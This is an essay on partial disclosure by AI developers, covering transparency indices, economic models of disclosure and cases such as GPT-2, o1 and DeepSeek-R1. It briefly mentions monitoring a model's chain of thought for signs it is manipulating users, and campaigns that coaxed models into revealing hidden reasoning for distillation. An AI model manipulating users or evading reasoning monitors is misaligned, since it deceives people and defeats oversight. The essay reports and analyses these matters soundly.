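# Announcing an AI capability while withholding how it works

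## What can an AI developer announce, and what can it hold back?

Partial disclosure means announcing a result or capability while withholding some of what others would need to reproduce or check it. In a joint statement with its competitor OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said the companies "are not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". More often, a company reports a model's exam scores but not its training data, or sells access to a model while keeping its inner workings on the company's own machines.

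### What there is to withhold

A developer builds an AI model in stages, and each stage produces something it can publish or keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, they feed this data to a neural network, a web of simple connected units, and an algorithm strengthens or weakens the connections when the network makes mistakes. The strengths of the connections are the model's weights, which are stored as numbers in a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A rival who knows how much of this computing effort, or "compute", went into a model can estimate what it would cost to match.

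In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the raw model with worked examples, or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. Recent gains have come increasingly from this stage and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, so the details of post-training have become more valuable to competitors. A capability's method consists of the training procedure, data, algorithms, prompts, tools and compute behind it.

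The last three stages turn the model into a product. Developers add components such as web search and content filters, put the system to use, and watch what happens. They have several ways to give people access:

- With open weights, anyone can download the file.
- With closed weights, the developer keeps the file and lets people use the model through a website or an API (application programming interface), a channel through which other people's software can send the model requests.
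- The developer can also admit only selected users, or use the model only inside the company.

Closed access is now the usual choice for important models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an API, the most common route. They did not release the training code for 80 of the models, and made it open source for only 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their most compute-intensive models.

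Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. This "chain of thought" can give an outsider some idea of how the model reached its conclusion, and developers can show it in full, in summary or not at all. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an audit of what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about this written reasoning, used a similar scale of full, partial and missing disclosure. Disclosure counted as partial if a developer gave a summary in place of the raw text, or if a result appeared only in a research paper and not in the documents that come with the model. The auditors singled out OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which were the first from any developer to report, as part of a standard release, how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought.

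A developer can also publish or withhold its records of incidents, such as security breaches and misuse, and the results of tests of what a model can do and what harm it might cause. Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a document about a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. "Model card" is an older term, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the two kinds of document overlap in practice. Some developers also publish a risk report, a written argument, with evidence, about how much danger their models pose.

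### Four forms of partial disclosure

These ingredients allow many combinations, but most cases fall under one of four headings.

- A claim without its method. The developer states that a system can do something and does not explain how it got there. In 2025 OpenAI reported that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, without publishing how it had trained the model.
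- A withheld model, or withheld weights. Outsiders can read about the model but cannot run it, or can run it only on the developer's terms. OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 are well-known cases, and in November 2026 OpenAI limited a cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).
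- A safety document that is redacted, late or missing. Redaction means removing a passage from the public version of a document that exists in full elsewhere. As Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) recounts, Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and Google took so long over the model card for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers pressed it about its public commitments.
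- A finding with a secret subject. The developer announces that it has discovered something and does not identify the thing. Readers of the December cryptography statement learned that weaknesses exist, but not which cryptographic schemes have them.

The headings overlap, as with OpenAI's olympiad model, which was both unreleased and unexplained. They are still worth separating because they leave outsiders in different positions. Someone who can use a model but does not know the method can at least test whether it does what the developer claims. Someone who has a detailed account of the method but no model has to spend the money to build one. If the subject itself is secret, an outsider may not know what to test.

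Developers sometimes publish a model in full, but this is unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the larger version of Apertus ranked first of 39 models for transparency, scoring 38 out of 42 on questions drawn from the documentation rules of the EU's AI Act. Mozilla also examined sixteen notable "open" releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

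At the other end, a developer can train a model, use it for its own research and never mention it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a growing problem, since companies increasingly use very capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. They want developers to disclose what such models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has in place and who is in charge of the models. Even a bare announcement lets evaluators and governments know that there is something to ask about, and lets rivals know that the result is possible.

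### Who is affected, and how

Rivals read an announcement to learn whether a result is possible and how to achieve it. Outside evaluators, who test models or examine safety claims without working for the developer, need enough access and detail to find errors. Governments can privately obtain information that the public never sees. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before telling the public, and Charnock and colleagues designed their list partly for the private reports that new laws require. Members of the public mostly have to rely on the announcement itself.

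Three effects on these groups matter most. The first is racing, in which developers work faster or spend less on safety because of what they believe about their rivals. An announcement can change those beliefs even if it contains nothing a rival could copy. The second is verification, in which someone other than the people who made a claim checks it. This can range from reading the evidence to testing the model to reproducing the whole result. The third is trust, meaning how far people rely on a developer's word and whether they have good grounds to. Trust doesn't depend only on verification, since people can trust a claim nobody has checked or distrust one that has passed every test.

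Publishing a method lets evaluators reproduce a result, but it also lets competitors and criminals do so. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the general problem the transparency-security trade-off: openness supports accountability and collaboration, while secrecy protects against people who would use the knowledge to do harm. How bad the trade-off is depends on what the developer discloses. Revealing how much water a company used to train a model is far less dangerous than revealing the details of a new cyberattack.

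### How much developers disclose

The most systematic attempt to measure what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and compute; 30 cover the model itself, including its tests, risks and release; and 36 cover what happens afterwards, from usage statistics to incident reporting. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, and their corrections and additions raised the average score by almost ten points.

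Even so the average came to only 40.69 out of 100, against 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral, the French developer, from 55 to 18. The average share of points that companies earned varied a great deal by area:

| Area | Average share of points |
| --- | --- |
| Data properties (size, languages, subject mix, outside access) | 15% |
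| Usage data | 25% |
| Compute | 26% |
| Impact (who uses the model, and for what) | 29% |
| Data acquisition | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release (terms of use, change logs and so on) | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

Companies are most willing to publish what customers need and what the law expects. They also like to publish test scores, which help sell models but are hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies reported tests of their model's capabilities at release, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a score comes from the model having seen the questions before. Only four companies published risk evaluations at release, and outsiders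 could repeat only IBM's.

Whether a company releases its model weights is a poor guide to how much else it discloses. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their flagship models and scored 32, 31 and 26, while Writer, which sells to businesses and keeps its weights closed, scored 72. Security doesn't fully explain what companies withhold either. Anthropic and Google had cited it as a reason for withholding other things, yet they were among eight companies that described how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences come mainly from how much each company cares about transparency, and the spread from 14 to 95 makes this plausible. But customer demand also seems to matter, since the three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask what went into a model.

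Disclosure probably declined less between 2024 and 2025 than the averages suggest. The researchers rewrote most of the Index for the 2025 edition, with 55 new indicators, 36 modified ones and only 9 left unchanged. Several became stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. The nine companies that appear in both editions fell by only five or six points on average, and the rest of the 17-point drop comes from companies joining and leaving. The four newcomers averaged under 22. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. The researchers searched for public information on companies that did not submit one, and those companies scored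 about half as high as the ones that did. Mistral was among them, which may account for part of its fall.

The answers that individual companies gave to the same question in both years are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments), then stopped disclosing the size. Mistral's flagship model went from open weights to closed. The fall in Meta's score is also hard to attribute to how the researchers gathered information, because Meta prepared its own report in both years. Seven of the nine returning companies lost points overall, while IBM gained 31 and Writer gained 16.

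The 2025 edition is still the latest as of early December 2026, so its scores describe the flagship models of May 2025. They do not cover models that companies had built but not released. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an October audit of what developers disclose about pre-training, took its 24 indicators from that edition.

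## Why announce a capability and keep the method?

Most developers disclose some of what they know and withhold the rest. Neither secrecy nor spreading knowledge can be their only aim, since even a bare announcement gives rivals some information, and withholding the method limits what others can learn. Long before there were AI companies, economists had explained why a firm might disclose only part of what it knows.

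### Selling an idea without showing it

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes a paradox in the market for information. A buyer can't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then the buyer "has in effect acquired it without cost". Suppose an engineer offers a company a better way to train a model. If the engineer explains the method fully, the company no longer needs to pay for it, but if the explanation is vague, the company has little reason to believe the method works.

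Arrow thought patents and contracts could only partly protect information, because using it productively reveals some of it and employees carry it to their next job. He gives the example of a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. Another inventor who hears about this may start testing chemically related metals, and so benefit from the discovery without having bought it. News of an AI capability alone can help rivals in the same way, by showing them where to look.

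An owner can also keep the information and be the only one to use it. Arrow doubted this would be worth much, since the owner may not be the best at exploiting it. AI developers are in a better position than Arrow's inventor because they can sell a model's answers through an API without handing over the weights or the recipe, and customers can judge the answers for themselves. Published test scores persuade people to try the model. A developer can therefore avoid much of the paradox by announcing the capability and keeping the method.

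Withholding the method doesn't fully protect a developer from copying, because competitors can train their own models on its model's answers, a practice called distillation. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies have begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, to detect distillation attempts.

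Investors are harder to convince than customers, since they are paying for future models they can't try. Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), in *Innovation and Communication*, modelled firms competing in research, where each firm knows more than outsiders about how likely it is to succeed and how soon. A firm with good prospects wants to share that news, but can do so only in ways that directly help its rivals. In an earlier summary of the model (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1980), the firm issues new shares to pay for an investment. If it reveals more, it raises the money on better terms, but its rivals become more likely to succeed first. It therefore reveals part of what it knows, and investors estimate the rest from that part.

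This describes the largest AI companies quite well. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing possibly record-size initial public offerings (first sales of shares to the public) in September 2026, and were trying to impress investors while reassuring governments. OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. Investors could take this announcement as evidence that the product was powerful, while regulators could take it as evidence that the company was cautious.

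There is some evidence that early product announcements help companies when they go public. The American Marketing Association (2022) reported on a *Journal of Marketing* study in which these announcements had a stronger effect on first-day returns than the study's other measures of innovation potential. Insiders, however, seemed to put more weight on the technology itself when deciding whether to sell their own shares.

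### When silence counts as bad news

A company with a mediocre model often can't hide it by saying nothing, according to arguments that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains the reasoning with students' grades, but it also applies to firms whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose only firms above 0.8 disclose their quality. Investors then know that a silent firm lies between 0 and 0.8, and value it at the average, 0.4. Every firm between 0.4 and 0.8 would therefore do better to disclose. Once those firms do, investors value a silent firm at only 0.2, so the firms above 0.2 disclose too. This continues until every firm except the very worst has a reason to disclose.

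Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom returned to it in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), a survey of "persuasion games", in which sellers choose what verifiable information to give buyers. The argument assumes that disclosure is free and truthful, and that everyone knows the firm has something to disclose. Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption of free disclosure in 1983, and in 1985 Ronald Dye allowed for outsiders who don't know whether the firm has anything to disclose.

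In Verrecchia's model a firm pays a cost, c, if it discloses. This could be the expense of getting someone to verify the claim, or the business it loses when rivals learn from it. A firm of quality x ends up with x − c if it discloses. If it stays silent, it gets whatever investors think a silent firm is worth. At some threshold quality, T, a firm is indifferent between the two. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, the firms below the threshold are worth T/2 on average, so:

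T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.2, firms above 0.4 disclose and investors value the silent ones at 0.2. A firm of quality 0.35 is much better than investors assume, but disclosure would leave it with only 0.15, so it stays silent. Once the cost reaches 0.5, even the best firm stays silent. Investors in this model still treat silence as a bad sign, but they can no longer assume that a silent firm is of the lowest quality.

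Firms also gain nothing on average from being able to disclose. In the example, the average price is 0.5 with or without disclosure, because the markdowns on silent firms offset the markups on the others, but 60% of firms pay the cost of disclosing. Smith notes that a firm would prefer to commit to never disclosing. This may be part of the appeal of a blanket policy against discussing training methods, since outsiders then can't learn much from any one refusal.

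In Dye's model, disclosure is free, but some firms have no information and can't prove it, so firms with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed. On the same 0-to-1 scale, if half of all firms have no information, informed firms stay silent below about 0.41. The threshold falls to about 0.31 if only a fifth have no information.

Verrecchia's model fits a withheld method better, because a developer knows how it trained its own model. Smith makes the same point about companies that redact passages from contracts they have to file. These companies have the information, so they probably withhold it because disclosing it would harm them. Dye's model fits unreleased models and dangerous findings better, since outsiders often don't know what a company has built or tested. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too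 unsafe* to report what staff thought of their companies' internal models. Without such leaks, an outsider can't distinguish a company that is keeping quiet about such a model from one that doesn't have it.

Both models leave out a lot that matters for AI. In both, the firm has a single fact to reveal or withhold, but an AI developer can reveal what a system does without revealing how it came to do it. Publishing a test score does the company little harm, while publishing the method could erase its lead. In Verrecchia's terms, the threshold for disclosure is low for the score and high for the method, which is probably the simplest explanation of why developers announce one and keep the other.

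The models also assume that no one lies, but capability claims are often hard to check, since few developers publish what an outsider would need to repeat their tests. If a weak developer can exaggerate, outsiders can infer less from a good score or from a missing one.

In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure is the same for every firm, which Smith describes as a common criticism. The method behind an outstanding AI model is worth more to a rival than the method behind an ordinary one, so the best developers may have the most reason to keep theirs secret. Verrecchia's model also includes only costs to the firm. If a published method helped criminals attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on other people, and it would affect the developer's decision only to the extent that the developer cared about them or expected to be held responsible.

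*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) addresses some of these gaps. It models an AI lab that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning lets defenders protect themselves, which also benefits the lab, because an industry-wide accident would hurt it too. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a competitor who reads the warning may conclude that the lab is ahead and bring forward its own research. The earlier research hurts the lab more if the lab really is ahead.

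In a made-up example, a warning is worth 3 to the lab, and the competitor speeds up after 30% of warnings. When that happens, an advanced lab loses 4 and a less advanced lab loses 1. The advanced lab will publish only if the burden of preparing the warning is less than 1.8 (3 minus 30% of 4). For the less advanced lab, the limit is 2.7. Advanced labs therefore withhold more of their warnings, and anyone who treats the published ones as typical will underestimate how advanced the field is. This result depends on Ding's assumption that an advanced lab has more to lose when a competitor speeds up.

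### Announcements aimed at rivals and customers

Ding also assumes that the competitor still has a chance of catching up. If the lead were too large, news of it would discourage the competitor, and an advanced lab would want the news to spread. Ding discusses two other 2026 papers about this motive. Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing a breakthrough partway through a project makes a competitor give up. Shao and colleagues study milestones, which encourage a competitor by showing that the project is feasible but discourage it by showing that the leader is further ahead. Firms disclose milestones when the discouragement is stronger.

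Publishing intermediate results can also convince a rival that the leader is committed to finishing, but the rival may learn something useful from them. By withholding the method, the leader can still show that it is ahead while helping the rival much less. A company that wanted only to scare off competitors would therefore have good reason to announce a capability without explaining it, even if it had no safety concerns.

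According to Smith's review of disclosure between competitors, good news specific to one firm, such as progress on its own technology, leads competitors to produce less, so the firm has reason to share it. Good news about the whole market leads them to produce more. A new AI capability is usually both kinds of news, since it shows that one company is ahead and that the capability is possible. How competitors respond probably depends on how far behind they think they are.

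Announcements can also help a company keep its customers. A business that is about to sign a long contract with one supplier may wait if another promises something better next spring. Making the promise takes little effort and nobody can test the product yet, so companies are tempted to announce too early or exaggerate. Software that a company announces and then delivers very late or never is known as vaporware. Buyers reasonably expect new versions to be better on average, so firms with only trivial improvements have a reason to present them as new too.

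Withholding the method makes such promises harder to judge, because specialists can't examine it to see whether it is likely to work. The main limit on exaggeration is the announcer's record. Arrow suggested that buyers who can't inspect information may go by the average value of similar information in the past. If so, a company that has disappointed its customers should gain less from its next announcement.

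### The reasons developers give

Developers don't usually mention investors or deterrence when they explain why they are withholding something. The reasons they do give mostly fall into four groups:

- Misuse: someone could use the details to cause harm.
- Commercial secrecy: competitors could copy work that was expensive to do.
- A request from a state: a government has asked the developer to hold something back, or has a say in what it publishes.
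- Time for defenders: the details will be safe to publish later, once the people at risk have protected themselves.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave two of these reasons. Citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, OpenAI withheld further details of GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. It disclosed only that GPT-4 was a Transformer, a standard neural network design, and that it had trained the model on public and licensed data to predict the next token, then refined it using human feedback.

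OpenAI disclosed much more about what GPT-4 could do. The report contains results from more than 30 exams and coding tests, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers. OpenAI also reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This disclosure illustrates Bhattacharya and Ritter's model well. It would interest investors because it suggests that the company can estimate what an expensive training run will achieve before paying for it. But the graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so competitors could see that the prediction worked but not how much compute GPT-4 had used.

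The report does not indicate how much each reason counted. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was franker that week. He acknowledged that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", Fortune (2023) reported, and added that many companies wanted to do the same thing. Fortune also raised legal liability connected with training material as a possible motive, which OpenAI had not given.

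In their December 2026 statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had also consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, but did not say whether it had asked them to leave out anything in particular. The statement does not mention commercial secrecy.

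Giving defenders time has become a common reason in 2026 for withholding a method. According to Ding, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders patch their software. The company handled unpatched flaws through coordinated disclosure, telling the people who could fix a flaw before telling everyone else. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter of a "limited window" for strengthening cyber defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

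### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

A developer often has both kinds of reason, so the reason it states is weak evidence of the one it acted on. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats companies that build or use automated decision systems as agents that the public, their principal, needs to supervise. Such a company may cite trade secrets, or the risk that people will game its system if they know how it works. Either claim can be true, but either can also be used to hide conduct that goes against the public interest.

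What a developer does is more informative, because the two kinds of reason predict different behaviour:

| Behaviour | If misuse is the main worry | If competition is the main worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of details to withhold | Details that would help an attacker, even if no rival wants them | Details that would help a rival, even if they are harmless |
| Private sharing | Vetted outsiders, including rivals' security staff | Almost nobody outside the company and its partners |
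| Access to the capability itself | Restricted, at some cost in sales | On sale to anyone who pays |
| After the danger has passed | The developer publishes | The developer waits until rivals have caught up |

The details OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 suggest a mainly commercial motive. The amount of compute it used would have helped another AI company far more than a scammer. OpenAI could reply that anything that helps others build such a model also spreads its risks. That argument has some merit, but it would turn every trade secret into a safety measure, and then no choice of details could count as evidence against a safety motive. Private sharing is a better test of motive, because a developer worried about spreading these risks can still show its methods to outsiders who don't build models. OpenAI did write that it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties,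 who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

The strongest evidence that companies withhold methods for safety reasons comes from comparing two of Anthropic's announcements about cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other applies to a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic explained both in detail. The weaknesses it announced in December were in cryptography that protects the internet, and Anthropic withheld its methods.

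Anthropic had much the same commercial interest in showing off its models on both occasions, but it disclosed less when the danger was greater. The comparison isn't perfect, because the December findings came from tests of unreleased models, which a company might be more secretive about anyway. The government's part in the December decisions could also explain some of the difference.

The secrecy about discovery timelines in the December statement fits the misuse explanation less well. A date would not obviously help anyone break a cipher, but it could help a competitor estimate how fast the unreleased models are improving, or a foreign government work out how long the United States has known.

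When restricting access costs a developer money, the restriction is more persuasive than a stated reason. OpenAI presumably gave up some sales when it limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, and it wouldn't have needed to do that just to keep its method secret. But exclusivity can also attract customers, and OpenAI's chief executive dismissed Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing".

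It is too early to apply the last test in the table to the December findings. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to safer cryptography in the first half of 2027, and the rest of the internet may take longer. If the aim was to give defenders time, the companies should be willing to publish their methods once most defenders have moved, but they have not set a date.

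## Does withholding the method stop others from reproducing the result?

In the cases outsiders can follow, withholding the method delayed others by months rather than years. The table shows the replication lag, which is the time between an announcement and the first independent reproduction of the result, for two AI models and a quantum computing result.

| Result | Date announced | What the developer withheld | Who reproduced it, and when | Clues they had |
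| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | Full-size weights, dataset, training code | A Munich student, before July 2019, unreleased; two Brown University graduates, August 2019 (6 months) | A technical paper, a smaller version of the model, open code for a similar model |
| o1 (OpenAI) | September 2024 | Weights, training details, raw reasoning | DeepSeek, January 2025 (4 months) | The general approach; possibly answers from OpenAI's models |
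| Quantum circuits (Google) | March 2026 | The circuits | A researcher at Inria in France, June 2026 (2 months) | The exact size of the circuits; an earlier paper by the same team |

"Reproduced" means something slightly different in each row. The Brown graduates followed OpenAI's method as far as they could work it out. DeepSeek reached similar scores by a method that may or may not resemble OpenAI's. The French researcher had a precise target because Google had published the size of its circuits.

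### GPT-2

The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and could write a page or so of coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the dataset, the training code and the full-size weights because people might use the model to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It published a technical paper and a much smaller version with 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in what it called a staged release: 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

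OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that some researchers could already reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich with no funding, was one of the first to try to reproduce GPT-2. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his own full-size model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers, according to OpenAI's final report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

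In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described how two master's students from Brown University, with no experience of language modelling, trained a 1.5-billion-weight model using about $50,000 worth of computing that Google provided. OpenAI had disclosed that it gathered its training text by following links that Reddit users had upvoted, so the students assembled a similar collection using a public archive of Reddit posts. They took most of their code from Grover, a comparable model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data, and tried several times to reach its researchers without success. Even so, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried.

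The Brown graduate students' copy of OpenAI's training data became more popular than their model. According to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading the dataset almost 500,000 times a month four years later. OpenAI had created demand for a public substitute by keeping its own dataset private.

The full-size model stayed off the internet for six months mostly because other people chose not to release it. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size version. Such restraint lasts only until one group disagrees. The Brown students thought that many others could do what they had done, and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so they published theirs later that month.

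It isn't clear that the delay did any good. By November, other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of evidence could mean that the delay worked, or that the model had never been very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse online, but attributed this to press coverage of the announcement, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. People rated the full-size model's text as only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

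MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected reactions. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown graduates, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release would not help much because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. OpenAI itself had largely come to agree that the work was easy to replicate. It no longer considered "security through obscurity" a valid strategy, because it had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, and motivated people could rebuild the rest.

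### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI published much less about o1, its first "reasoning" model, but it did disclose the general approach. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that the company had used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to teach the model to work through problems in writing before answering. Graphs showed scores rising with more of this training and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Competitors could tell from these results which line of research was worth funding.

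OpenAI withheld the training algorithm and the data, and showed users a summary of the model's chain of thought instead of the raw text. It said it had weighed user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the chain of thought for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating the user. Monitoring is more informative if the developer hasn't trained the chain of thought to look acceptable, and OpenAI did not want to show users a chain of thought without that training. This is a respectable safety argument for hiding it, but the commercial motive would have led to the same decision.

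DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had all put their own reasoning models online by the end of 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 with its weights and an account of how it trained the model.

The core of the method, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it, is simple. DeepSeek's researchers started with an ordinary pre-trained model and had it write 16 attempts at each question. A program checked the final answers, comparing mathematical answers with the known solution and running computer code against tests. It rewarded correct answers, and also answers in the required format. The researchers then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

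score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and each earns a reward of 1, ignoring the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those with positive scores.

At this stage the researchers provided no examples of good reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, still began to write longer answers, check its own work and try alternative approaches. In the revised version of the paper, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rises from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, slightly above the figure OpenAI had reported for o1. R1 went through further training stages, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

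A similar score shows that a competitor could reach the same level without OpenAI's recipe, and possibly without its hidden reasoning, but not that OpenAI had used a similar method.

### Learning from a rival's answers

The doubt about the hidden reasoning arises because a company can copy another model's abilities without working out how its developer produced them. It can do this through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Developers also routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

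Hiding the chain of thought makes distillation less effective. The answer to an AIME problem is a single number, and a model trained on thousands of these answers learns little about how to solve new problems. The chain of thought contains the intermediate steps. DeepSeek showed how useful these steps are when it distilled R1 into several smaller models, which then outperformed their standard versions.

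Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Developers have since made more detailed accusations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach, so such campaigns are difficult to spot.

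In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies allege that DeepSeek ran organised campaigns, aimed partly at reasoning, to train R1 and V3, the model underlying R1. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Martindale also pointed out that companies can buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to block.

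Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't fully protect it either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a campaign, active since at least early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. The operators manipulated their conversations with the models to get the reasoning out, rather than breaking into a database.

These accusations come from companies that compete with the accused and from a government that sees China as a rival. The agencies claim that distillation has made development significantly faster and cheaper. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the published figures do not show how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector, and that a count of exchanges is weak evidence of how much any one model gained.

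If the agencies are right about R1, the o1 case is weaker evidence that competitors can work out a method from an announcement, because they may have learned a good deal from the product instead. A developer whose competitors learn from its product would gain little from publishing less about its training, and more from controlling who can use the model and what those users see.

### Google's quantum circuits

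An outsider matched Google's result without distillation, since Google had no product to query. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects cryptocurrencies and much else on the internet. No existing quantum computer can break it, but a large enough one could. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced that Google had reduced the estimated size of such a computer. The new estimate is fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and Toffoli gates are operations that largely determine how long the computation takes.

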